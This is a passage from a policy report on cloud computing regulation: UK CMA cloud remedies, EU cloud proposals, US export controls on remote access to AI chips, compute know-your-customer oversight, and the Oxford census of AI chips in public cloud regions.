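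GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* argued at an earlier stage that leaving out AI chips made the CMA miss a wave of investment by newer competitors such as Oracle and AI start-ups. Microsoft has made a similar argument. But a company can't run its payroll economically on an Nvidia rack, so a new GPU cloud gives it no new alternative to AWS for that work.

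The CMA's findings are of limited use to a company that rents GPUs, because the market shares it reports cover general cloud companies and are a poor guide to who has H100s or Blackwell racks to rent. CoreWeave, which has often been first with Nvidia's newest chips, has no separate share in the CMA's summary.

### From a recommendation to voluntary promises

The investigators recommended that the CMA's board prioritise considering AWS and Microsoft for strategic market status. This designation, under a 2024 law, lets the CMA impose binding conduct rules on a powerful technology company. They believed it was the only effective way to deal with all the problems they had found.

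Microsoft said the report ignored how competitive the cloud market had become and how fast Google was growing, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Must Face Tougher UK Antitrust Probe, CMA Says*. AWS called the proposal "unwarranted". It warned that uncertainty over regulation could make the UK a global outlier, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*.

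In March 2026 the board instead accepted voluntary changes to the companies' cloud businesses and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software. AWS and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers for at least 180 days after they decide to switch, and to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds. A customer qualifies even if it moves only one service. AWS refunds the transfer cost as credits, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

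The companies also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to give rivals a way to request better technical links. AWS wrote the new fee terms into an addendum that applies automatically to UK contracts, and Microsoft promised to amend its contracts too, so customers should be able to enforce the fee terms themselves. Because the CMA didn't impose binding rules, it can't fine either company for a disappointing product or a slow reply to a rival's request.

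Microsoft promised to make the changes promptly and pointed out that Google's cloud had grown faster than its own in late 2025 (*Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice*, 2026). Amazon was still disappointed by the 2025 recommendation but called its later talks with the CMA productive (*Delivering good outcomes for UK customers*, 2026). The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, asked the CMA to act quickly if the companies broke their promises (Computer Weekly, *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*).

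The CMA's board argues that voluntary changes take effect sooner and that it can still open a formal investigation. An argument against relying on them is that companies have more reason to make the changes that cost them little. Losing egress fees matters little to a hyperscaler, but Microsoft could lose customers by changing its licence prices. The CMA had seen no material progress on licences by March.

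On 16 October the CMA reported that both companies had dropped their fees for customers who leave and had begun linking their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's. It wants them to work next on how employees' logins and permissions carry over between clouds. It will publish another update in spring 2027 and may still open a full cloud investigation. Its announcement did not include the number of customers who had switched since the changes, which is the best test of whether they work.

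The CMA also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. Consultation closed on 13 November, according to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026), and the CMA must decide by February 2027. If it grants the status, it will look at how Microsoft's licences affect customers' choice of cloud.

Microsoft rejected the CMA's view of its software. It welcomed what it described as an acknowledgement that its position in cloud doesn't justify designation, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. In its own announcement, however, the CMA kept open the option of a cloud investigation. AWS also welcomed the update and pointed to its new tools for customers who use several clouds.

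### A customer with 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for three years at $2.35 per GPU-hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026, for a total of about $61.8 million. Halfway through, the company wants to move itself and one petabyte of data to another cloud. Assume egress would normally cost $0.05 per gigabyte, and four engineers, each costing $400,000 a year, need a month to rebuild the network and cluster software.

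| Cost of leaving | Amount | EU Data Act | UK promises (AWS and Microsoft only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | $50,000 | No more than cost now; free from 12 January 2027 | Free for at least 180 days |
| Engineers' time | $133,000 | Provider must give information and support | New links and tools may save some time |
| Remaining 18 months' rent | Up to $30.9 million | Two months' notice, but the provider can charge a penalty | No change |

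The new rules remove a fee that makes up less than 0.2% of the total. If the company also changed chips, it would have to pay to port its software, which neither the Act nor the UK promises would cover.

Whether switching makes sense depends on the termination penalty. If the company owes all the remaining rent, switching is not worthwhile at any price a rival charges. If the penalty is a quarter of the remaining rent, or $7.7 million, the company saves money only if a rival charges less than about $1.75 an hour. With no penalty, a rival could win the business by charging a few cents less.

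The company is better off waiting until the contract ends, when it has no rent left to pay off. It will probably want to run both clouds for a month during the move, which costs about $1.7 million extra. The egress fee is still under 3% of the cost of leaving. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the abolition of egress fees "benignly unproductive", and for this customer they are right. Abolishing the fees does more for research groups with a lot of data and few GPUs.

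A UK company renting from a neocloud would have to rely on the terms of its own contract, because the promises AWS and Microsoft made do not apply to neoclouds and the Data Act protects only customers in the EU.

### EU proposals for more capacity

The company also needs a cloud with 1,000 free GPUs, which was hard to find for most of 2026. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), published on 3 June 2026, is partly meant to increase supply. It would require member states to write national cloud and AI strategies and set up zones where data centres get faster permits, according to Data Centre & Network News' *EUDCA welcomes European cloud and AI plans*. Governments could also pool their unused cloud capacity, according to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US*.

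These measures would help most when buildings and power are the main constraint. When chips are scarce, as in 2026, a new European data centre would mostly compete with other sites for the same GPUs. Pooling would help only if governments had suitable idle chips.

The rest of the proposal mainly concerns how public bodies buy cloud services. It sets four levels of assurance, ranging from keeping data in the EU to full control over the software supply chain. The third level requires EU ownership and control, though the Commission could recognise some foreign providers. The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need the fourth level, according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

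Non-EU companies have called the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), but Techzine calculates that only 15 of the 120 points in a tender would serve purely to favour European providers. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the public sector to keep buying much as it does now. The Commission has not yet specified whether computing for AI training would face different requirements from other cloud services, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*.

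The proposal was still listed as legislation in progress when the Parliament updated its briefing on 18 November. The Parliament and the member states must agree on a text, and the Commission is aiming for adoption in late 2027. By March 2026 the Commission had also opened investigations into whether to designate AWS and Microsoft as "gatekeepers" in cloud services, which would give them further duties under EU competition rules for large digital platforms.

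## US controls on renting AI chips to customers abroad

US export controls restrict which customers a cloud can serve, whereas the EU and UK rules are meant to help customers leave one. Until November 2026, the US controls dealt almost entirely with shipping chips, so a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia GPU could often rent one in Malaysia or Indonesia and use it over the internet.

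### Why renting escaped the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced its main export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls also apply to chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because BIS regulates foreign products that depend on US technology.

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. It controls data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is about 16,000.

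Since October 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send these chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers regarded BIS's 2026 guidance on such purchases as a clarification.

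BIS had advised that a company renting out computing capacity isn't exporting anything, because it doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Cloud companies had operated on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

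### What Chinese companies rented

The best-documented case involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in 32 GB200 racks by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth up to $100 million. US politicians were particularly worried that the Indonesian operator bought the racks only after it had found the Chinese customer. Press reports also claimed that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

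US clouds also had Chinese customers. According to ServerNews, reports emerged in 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle, and Chinese companies had used restricted chips through AWS and Azure since at least 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the US government more recently alleged that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia.

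One analyst estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that the share could be about a third by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Neither figure can be checked against the rental contracts, because the Chinese firms and the data centre operators don't publish them.

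Most of these rentals appeared to be lawful. If an Indonesian company could legally buy the chips for its own cloud business, the published rules did not clearly stop it from renting them to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as companies built data centres to serve China. Some chips probably also went to China illegally.

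In November 2026, BIS took a stricter view of past deals, saying that the 2023 wording, "for an entity", had always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly and data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It advised companies that had broken this rule to report themselves. BIS's reading would not cover a Chinese firm renting a tenth of a large Malaysian site. It might cover INF Tech's supplier, depending on how much of the site's capacity INF Tech used. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals contestable.

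### Customer checks without a ban

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. A provider would have had to verify each customer's identity, find out who ultimately owned the account, and make its foreign resellers do the same. It would also have had to certify its procedures to the department every year and report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

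The proposal would have let the government know who was renting chips, but it would not have stopped an ordinary Chinese company from renting them. It also covered only US providers and their resellers, so it would not have applied to an Indonesian cloud with its own Nvidia racks, like the one that served INF Tech. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the requirement to report AI training.

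### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for the US's closest partners, small orders and approved data-centre companies.

The approved status built on BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024), which let BIS vet a data centre in advance so that suppliers could ship to it without a separate licence each time. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company based in the US or one of 18 partner countries could get this status for its data centres around the world if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the US and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A US company also had to keep at least half in the US.

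These limits required a US cloud with a million H100-equivalents to keep at least 500,000 in the US and at most 250,000 outside the partner countries. It could keep no more than 70,000 in Malaysia.

A cloud without approved status would have competed for a national quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years. It could also have used an exception for small orders, which let each buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Export Compliance Daily. That is about 1,700 H100s. Hyperscalers had the resources to do the paperwork for approved status and would have kept growing abroad, while a new neocloud in Malaysia or India might have been limited to a few thousand chips.

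The rule would also have required some buyers in partner countries to certify that they would not pass computing power on to other countries, including by renting out access, according to Hogan Lovells. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have had to receive the certificate before the chips left.

Chip companies disliked the quotas. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) argued that the rule was based on poor data and covered mainstream products, including older chips, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it didn't publish a replacement for 18 months.

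### A bill in Congress and a rule from BIS

In January 2026, BIS began considering licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, under conditions that include buyers checking their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to Federal Register (2026). The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology, as it does for exports, and penalise companies that break the rules. BIS would still have to decide which rentals need a licence.

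The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, which is unusual for an export control. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). He returned as chief executive on 23 November.

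The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. It equals about 750 H100s, less than half of what a buyer could have imported each year under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about three times the limit even if each counted as only one H100.

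The licence requirement can also apply after the sale. If a Malaysian cloud buys 5,000 GPUs for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. This applies whether or not a US company runs the data centre.

A supplier must now find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a breach. The checks also cover the customers' own clients, because the rules apply even when a Singaporean firm rents GPUs to train a model for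 a Chinese company.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case. Companies can rent chips without a licence for systems that only rank or recommend content or products, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly. US hyperscalers can therefore get chips more easily than local neoclouds in those countries.

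| Measure | What it would ask of a cloud | Clouds it would cover | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Identify foreign customers and report large training runs | US clouds and their foreign resellers | Not adopted under Biden |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Get approved status and limit chips by location, or accept small volumes | Clouds importing advanced chips in most of the world | Never enforced; repealed 19 November 2026 |
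| Remote Access Security Act | Get a licence for remote access where BIS requires one | Clouds offering controlled chips to foreign customers | Passed the House, not the Senate |
| November 2026 rule | Check who owns customers; get a licence to give Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s | Data centres outside the US | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

### What the November rule may not reach

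The rule may be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate renting. BIS says the rule falls within its existing powers because it regulates what happens to exported chips. That argument looks strongest for a new shipment to a data centre with a known Chinese tenant, and weaker for a foreign cloud that signs a new customer for chips it has owned for years.

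The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the US. A chip that Oracle installs in Texas never leaves the country, so renting it to ByteDance involves no export or transfer abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would apply more naturally to such rentals because it regulates the customer's access instead of the chip's movement. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are already exploring data centres in the US and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the newspaper that such arrangements would be risky and that large enough clusters would be hard to find.

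Within days of the rule, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times. Tencent said that having less computing power could delay its next models. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. That limit matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but is much looser than the new one. A cloud provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese firms and stay within Nvidia's limit, but it would need a BIS licence to rent them more than about 750.

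The restriction's long-term benefit to US interests is disputed. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese labs. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has reportedly been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, and losing access to rented Nvidia GPUs gives other Chinese labs a reason to do the same. Labs that switch also leave the cloud providers whose records US officials could have requested.

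### Clouds as intermediaries for regulators

Both the 2024 proposal and the November rule make clouds and their suppliers do checks on the government's behalf. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had made the case for such a scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that controlling rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a government can limit the quantity and have access cut off at any time, whereas a chip already sold is much harder to take back.

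Under the proposed scheme, the government would set a computing threshold high enough not to affect ordinary customers. Providers would check the identity of customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers. The proposal also called for other countries to adopt similar checks, since a customer refused in one country could otherwise rent in another.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and Egan wrote with six others, extended the idea from identity checks to record keeping, verification and enforcement. If a law required developers to declare training runs above a certain size, a cloud provider would record how many chips each customer used and for how long, compare those records with the developer's declaration, and stop the service if a regulator ordered it to. None of this necessarily requires reading the customer's data.

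Many AI developers would be wary of giving this job to cloud companies that compete with them. A scheme would need to limit who within a cloud company can see the records.

### One training run, several providers

The 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that California has since adopted in its law on frontier AI. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at most, and suppose a training run achieves 40% of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the number of chips needed is:

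*10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 H100s*

The run would cost about $164 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour. A single cloud providing all the chips could easily work out that the run might cross the threshold. If two clouds each provided 14,500 chips, each would handle only 5 × 10^25 operations, and neither would see the total.

A regulator could catch this split by counting the most operations the chips could have done, without allowing for the 40%. Each half would then count as 1.25 × 10^26 operations, so both clouds would report it. With three clouds, each share would count as only about 0.83 × 10^26, so none would report it. Lowering the threshold would catch the three-way split but also cover more customers who are far from the frontier.

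Slow links between clouds give regulators some protection, at least for now, because a developer training across two sites at once would probably waste much of the computing power it rented.

It also doesn't apply if the developer uses the clouds one after the other. The developer could train on 29,000 chips at one cloud for 50 days, save the model and continue at another for 50 more. Copying even ten terabytes of saved files would cost about $900 at AWS's list price. Each cloud would again see half of the run, and the chips at the two sites wouldn't need to communicate.

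Contracts make it expensive to hide the size of a run by splitting it between two clouds, especially in a shortage. If each cloud insisted on a one-year commitment, the developer would owe each about $600 million for 50 days of use. A start-up couldn't afford that, but a large lab might have enough other work to keep both clusters busy, and would then pay little extra.

Shared reporting would deal with both kinds of split. Each cloud would report large rentals to a single authority, which would add them up by customer. The authority would need to know when accounts under different company names have the same owner, so the ownership checks in the 2024 proposal and the November rule matter here too. The system should be easier to operate than it sounds, because a regulator interested in runs of this size could start with the few providers, perhaps a dozen, that can rent out such large clusters.

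Another option is to put the duty on the developer, who always knows the total. A lab with staff and customers in the US has a lot to lose by lying, and a regulator could check its figures against the clouds' records. This works much worse for export controls, because BIS can't expect a Chinese lab that rents GPUs through a shell company to declare its training runs.

The November rule partly deals with splitting by adding together "linked data centres", meaning sites connected so closely that they work as a single pool. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites check whether BIS would count them together, and consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

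Unconnected clouds are harder to deal with. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated clouds, 7,000 in total, without any cloud crossing the limit. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, but it could run experiments or serve finished models to users. The limit is strict for a single cloud, since 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

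### How far US law reaches abroad

Shared reporting only works if governments can compel cloud providers to report. A country normally has authority over data centres on its territory, but international law also recognises some authority over its companies abroad. The US can try to regulate a Microsoft data centre in Spain because Microsoft is American, though Spain and the EU also have a claim to regulate it.

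*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this applies by looking up who operated each of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the US. The projects had about $360 billion in announced investment. An earlier Oxford census of AI chips in public clouds had started from where the chips are.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
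|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for about half of the value because they tend to be the largest. In 26 countries, all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could trace to an operator was in projects run by US companies.

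They then combined this with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the US. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% means US law could reach 76% of the total, through either territory or the operator's nationality. Using the share for AI projects instead of 48% raises the total to 80%.

The figure could be too low or too high. The calculation treats all projects with unknown operators as non-American. If US companies ran about 75% of those projects, the same share as they run of the others, the total would rise to roughly 89%. But the sample probably misses many Chinese data centres, because companies and officials there publish less, and including them would lower the total. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscalers' data centres, which leaves out smaller sites. The researchers also used investment as a stand-in for computing power, stopped collecting data in late 2024, and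 included projects that may never open.

The estimate measures possible US legal authority, but exercising that authority would be harder. If Washington ordered Microsoft to cut off a customer in Spain, the Spanish government might object, and Richardson and colleagues expect such conflicting claims to need negotiation. The figures also show foreign governments that a data centre on their soil may be subject to another country's law. For example, an Indian start-up renting from AWS in Mumbai depends partly on decisions in Washington.

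### When the chips are sold

Once a US company sells chips to a foreign one, the US can no longer control their use through a US operator. American companies designed the GPUs in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues found GPU information. Export controls apply to those chips even where no US company runs the site, but BIS has to enforce the controls from a distance.

| Arrangement | Who can see how the chips are used | Who can stop a customer quickly | Main US legal hold |
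|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud rents out chips abroad | The US cloud | The US cloud | Authority over the company, plus export rules |
| Foreign cloud buys US chips and rents them out | The foreign cloud | The foreign cloud | Export rules on the chips |
| Foreign company buys US chips for its own use | The buyer | Nobody outside the company | Export licence and its conditions |

If a foreign cloud ignores the rules, the US can refuse it more chips, blacklist it or press its government to act, but the chips it already has keep running. Threatening to cut off supplies works best against clouds that want the next generation of chips, as most do while chips are scarce, and worst against those that have bought all they need.

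Google and Amazon's plans to sell their own chips extend this issue beyond Nvidia. When Google Cloud was the only place to use a TPU, a US company could see every customer and refuse any of them. That will remain largely true of the TPU clouds run by Oracle and Crux, which are also US companies. But when a foreign company buys a TPU system, BIS will have to rely on that company's records to find out who is using it.

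## The Oxford census of AI chips in public cloud regions

A government that wants to regulate AI through data centres first has to know whether its territory contains any AI chips. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins describe *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) as the first attempt to map the chips that public clouds offer around the world. They used the clouds' own catalogues. Two of the three work at the Oxford Internet Institute.

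### What the researchers counted

A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area. A customer who rents a GPU must choose a region, and not every region offers every chip. In October 2023 the Oxford researchers checked the websites and customer screens of six companies, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud from the US and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. For each region they recorded whether a customer could select any of five Nvidia GPUs. These were the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020, the H100, and two chips Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits on China. They left out TPUs and other in-house chips for practical reasons.

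The census found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the five GPUs. China had 27 of these regions and the US had 22, together almost as many as the other 28 countries combined. But most of the Chinese regions offered only the old V100, and none had the H100. Eight of the nine regions with the H100 were in the US, and the other was in the Netherlands.

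The researchers also asked ten experts, including three from the hyperscalers, to explain this pattern. Export controls explain China's older chips but not Brazil's. One interviewee said that few customers train large models, so a cloud does better with "a few super units" than with capacity everywhere. Developers can usually send a training job to the US without losing much speed, but a voice assistant responds faster from a data centre near its users. This would explain why the V100 had spread more widely than the A100.

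### Compute North, South and Desert

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best GPU on offer there.

| Class | Best GPU in the country's regions | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suited to training | 17 | US, China, Japan, UK, India |
| Compute South | V100, better suited to running finished models | 13 | Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Switzerland |
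| Compute Desert | None | All others | Kenya, Poland, United Arab Emirates |

The classes describe what a government could do with its authority over local data centres. A Compute North country could require developers to have their models and data audited before training. A Compute South country could decide which finished models run on local machines, but would have little influence over how developers build them. A Compute Desert country has neither option, though a rich one could build its own computing centre or put pressure on other governments.

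Ten of the 17 northern countries each qualified because of a single region with the A100, and without it they would have dropped one or two classes. The census also can't show whether those regions had enough chips to train a large model.

"Desert" is also easy to misread. The census shows only that the six companies offered no GPUs in these places, though TIME described them as having none for hire at all. Finland is classed as a desert, yet the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani has 11,912 AMD GPUs. Finland therefore isn't short of chips in the way that Kenya is, although a Finnish start-up can't simply rent LUMI like a cloud, because it is a public machine built mainly for research.

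### Nine clouds and three questions

The same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeated the census for *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025). Compute sovereignty is a government's control over the computing that its country depends on. They added three European clouds, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the original six. The nine hold about 70% of the global market.

The Oxford census covered 225 public cloud regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries. Customers could rent chips fit for training in 24 of these countries, and only chips for inference in the other nine.

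The number of countries with training chips rose from 17 to 24, but the two counts aren't strictly comparable because the later one covers more clouds and chipmakers. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one V100 region in 2023, but the later count found accelerators in only one South American country, Brazil. Clouds may have withdrawn the old GPUs, or the researchers may have stopped counting them.

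The paper examines how much AI computing each country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres there, and which countries' companies made the chips.

US companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 of the regions were in the US, so US companies ran at least 61 abroad. EU countries hosted 27, but European companies ran only six worldwide, so companies from outside Europe ran at least 21 of the EU's regions.

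Only the US and China host accelerators made by domestic companies, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

### The UK, question by question

In October 2023 the UK had six cloud regions, two of which offered both the A100 and the V100. That put it in the Compute North, so it could in principle have imposed conditions on training in those two regions.

None of the nine clouds in the census is British, so every UK region it covers belongs to a foreign company. A different Oxford team reached a similar view in 2026. Amro Awad, an engineer on that team, told the University of Oxford that foreign providers overwhelmingly own and operate the UK's computing through a control plane, the software that assigns machines to customers. He said servers in Britain could become unusable if a provider or its government restricted access.

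This result depends partly on which clouds the census covers. Nscale, one of Anthropic's suppliers, is based in London, but its public cloud is too small to be among the nine. The paper acknowledges that local clouds outside the census may add meaningfully to their home countries' capacity.

The UK also has no domestic chip maker in the census. Both of its GPU regions in 2023 ran on Nvidia hardware. Moving British workloads to OVHcloud would replace an American cloud owner with a French one, but the chips would most likely still be Nvidia's.

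France does better than the UK on ownership because OVHcloud is French, but both countries rely equally on foreign chips. Only the US, China and a few European countries count as sovereign under the paper's strictest test, which combines location and ownership.

Each question also suggests a different policy. If the UK persuaded Microsoft to build another AI region there, the country would host more chips and British companies would have a nearer supply. But the site would use British land, power and water, and it would not reduce the country's dependence on foreign owners.

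### How often rival clouds share a country

The published table for 2023 gives the number of regions in each country but doesn't break them down by company. The counts still put an upper limit on competition, since two rivals can't both offer a chip in a country where only one region has it. The limits below come from counting the table's rows.

| GPU | Countries with at least one region offering it | Countries with two or more |
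|---|---|---|
| V100 | 27 | 16 |
| A100 | 17 | 7 |
| H100 | 2 | 1 |
| Any of the five | 30 | 16 |

In 14 of the 30 countries, only one of the six clouds offered any of these GPUs. The true number is probably higher, because eight of the other 16 countries had just two GPU regions, and the same company may have owned both.

Choice shrinks quickly with newer chips. For the H100, the US was the only country where any of the six cloud providers could have competed with each other. Including CoreWeave and Oracle would raise some of these figures.

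South Korea had four GPU regions, but only one offered the A100, and the other three offered only the V100. The Oxford Internet Institute lists Seoul among seven locations for Amazon's A100 machine, the P4d. If that list was the same in October 2023, a Korean company that wanted to rent an A100 in the country from one of the six clouds had to use Amazon.

That company could also have rented A100s in Tokyo or Virginia. The World Bank calls computing "highly tradable across borders" and advises governments to weigh the cost of attracting data centres against their own circumstances. For a training job with no legal limits on its data, the number of rival clouds worldwide matters more than the number in one country. Local choice matters for hospital records that can't leave the country and for services that need a fast response. Renting from abroad also has drawbacks. The Decoder reports that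 some Kenyan start-ups work at night because overseas machines are cheaper then.

Competing clouds in the same country almost always depend on the same chip maker. The 2023 census can't be used to test this because it counted only Nvidia's GPUs. But when the researchers made their later count, no cloud yet offered a rival's in-house chip, so two competitors could share an accelerator only if it was a merchant chip, usually an Nvidia GPU and occasionally one from AMD.

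ITPro reports that most of the chips in the later count were Nvidia's. Voronoi puts the combined share of US chip makers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, at over 95%. Voronoi describes this as a share of the world's accelerators, but the researchers counted the regions that offer chips, so the census can't support a claim about the number of chips.

### What a listing leaves out

Suppose one country has three regions with 500 H100s each, and another has one region with 50,000. The census would rank the first country higher because it has three H100 regions rather than one, even though the second has more than 30 times as many chips.

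Hyperscalers treat the number of chips they have as highly confidential, and none of the interviewees would give a figure. They said some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them. They generally expected US regions to have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. If so, counting chips instead of regions would widen the gap between the US and most other countries.

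Catalogues also don't show prices or waiting times. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out in February 2026, but a census taken then would presumably have recorded the same regions as offering them.

The census leaves out much of the world's AI computing. It excludes private clusters such as Meta's because the public can't rent them, and neoclouds because the researchers covered only the largest public clouds. Dedicated sites barely affect the total, since even a campus as large as Amazon's Project Rainier would add at most one region.

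Later reports that cite the census often omit these qualifications. Deloitte cites it for the claim that US and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI compute, but the figures show only that those companies run 126 of the 132 AI regions belonging to nine selected clouds. The reported number of countries also varies, from 32 in The Decoder to 34 in Deloitte. This might be because sources differ in how they count places such as Hong Kong, which the 2023 study counted separately from mainland China.

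### Criticism and the OECD's version

Richardson and colleagues criticised the first study for considering only a government's authority over its territory, when it may also have authority over its companies abroad. The Oxford team had already noted this gap in 2024 and called for research on the nationality of cloud providers. Its 2025 paper included a count by owner, so the criticism applies mainly to the first study.

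In the Oxford census, American clouds ran at least 61 of the 106 AI regions outside the US, or about 58%. This is close to the 56% that Richardson and colleagues found by investment value, but the match is partly luck, because the census covers only nine companies and their dataset has many projects with no known operator.

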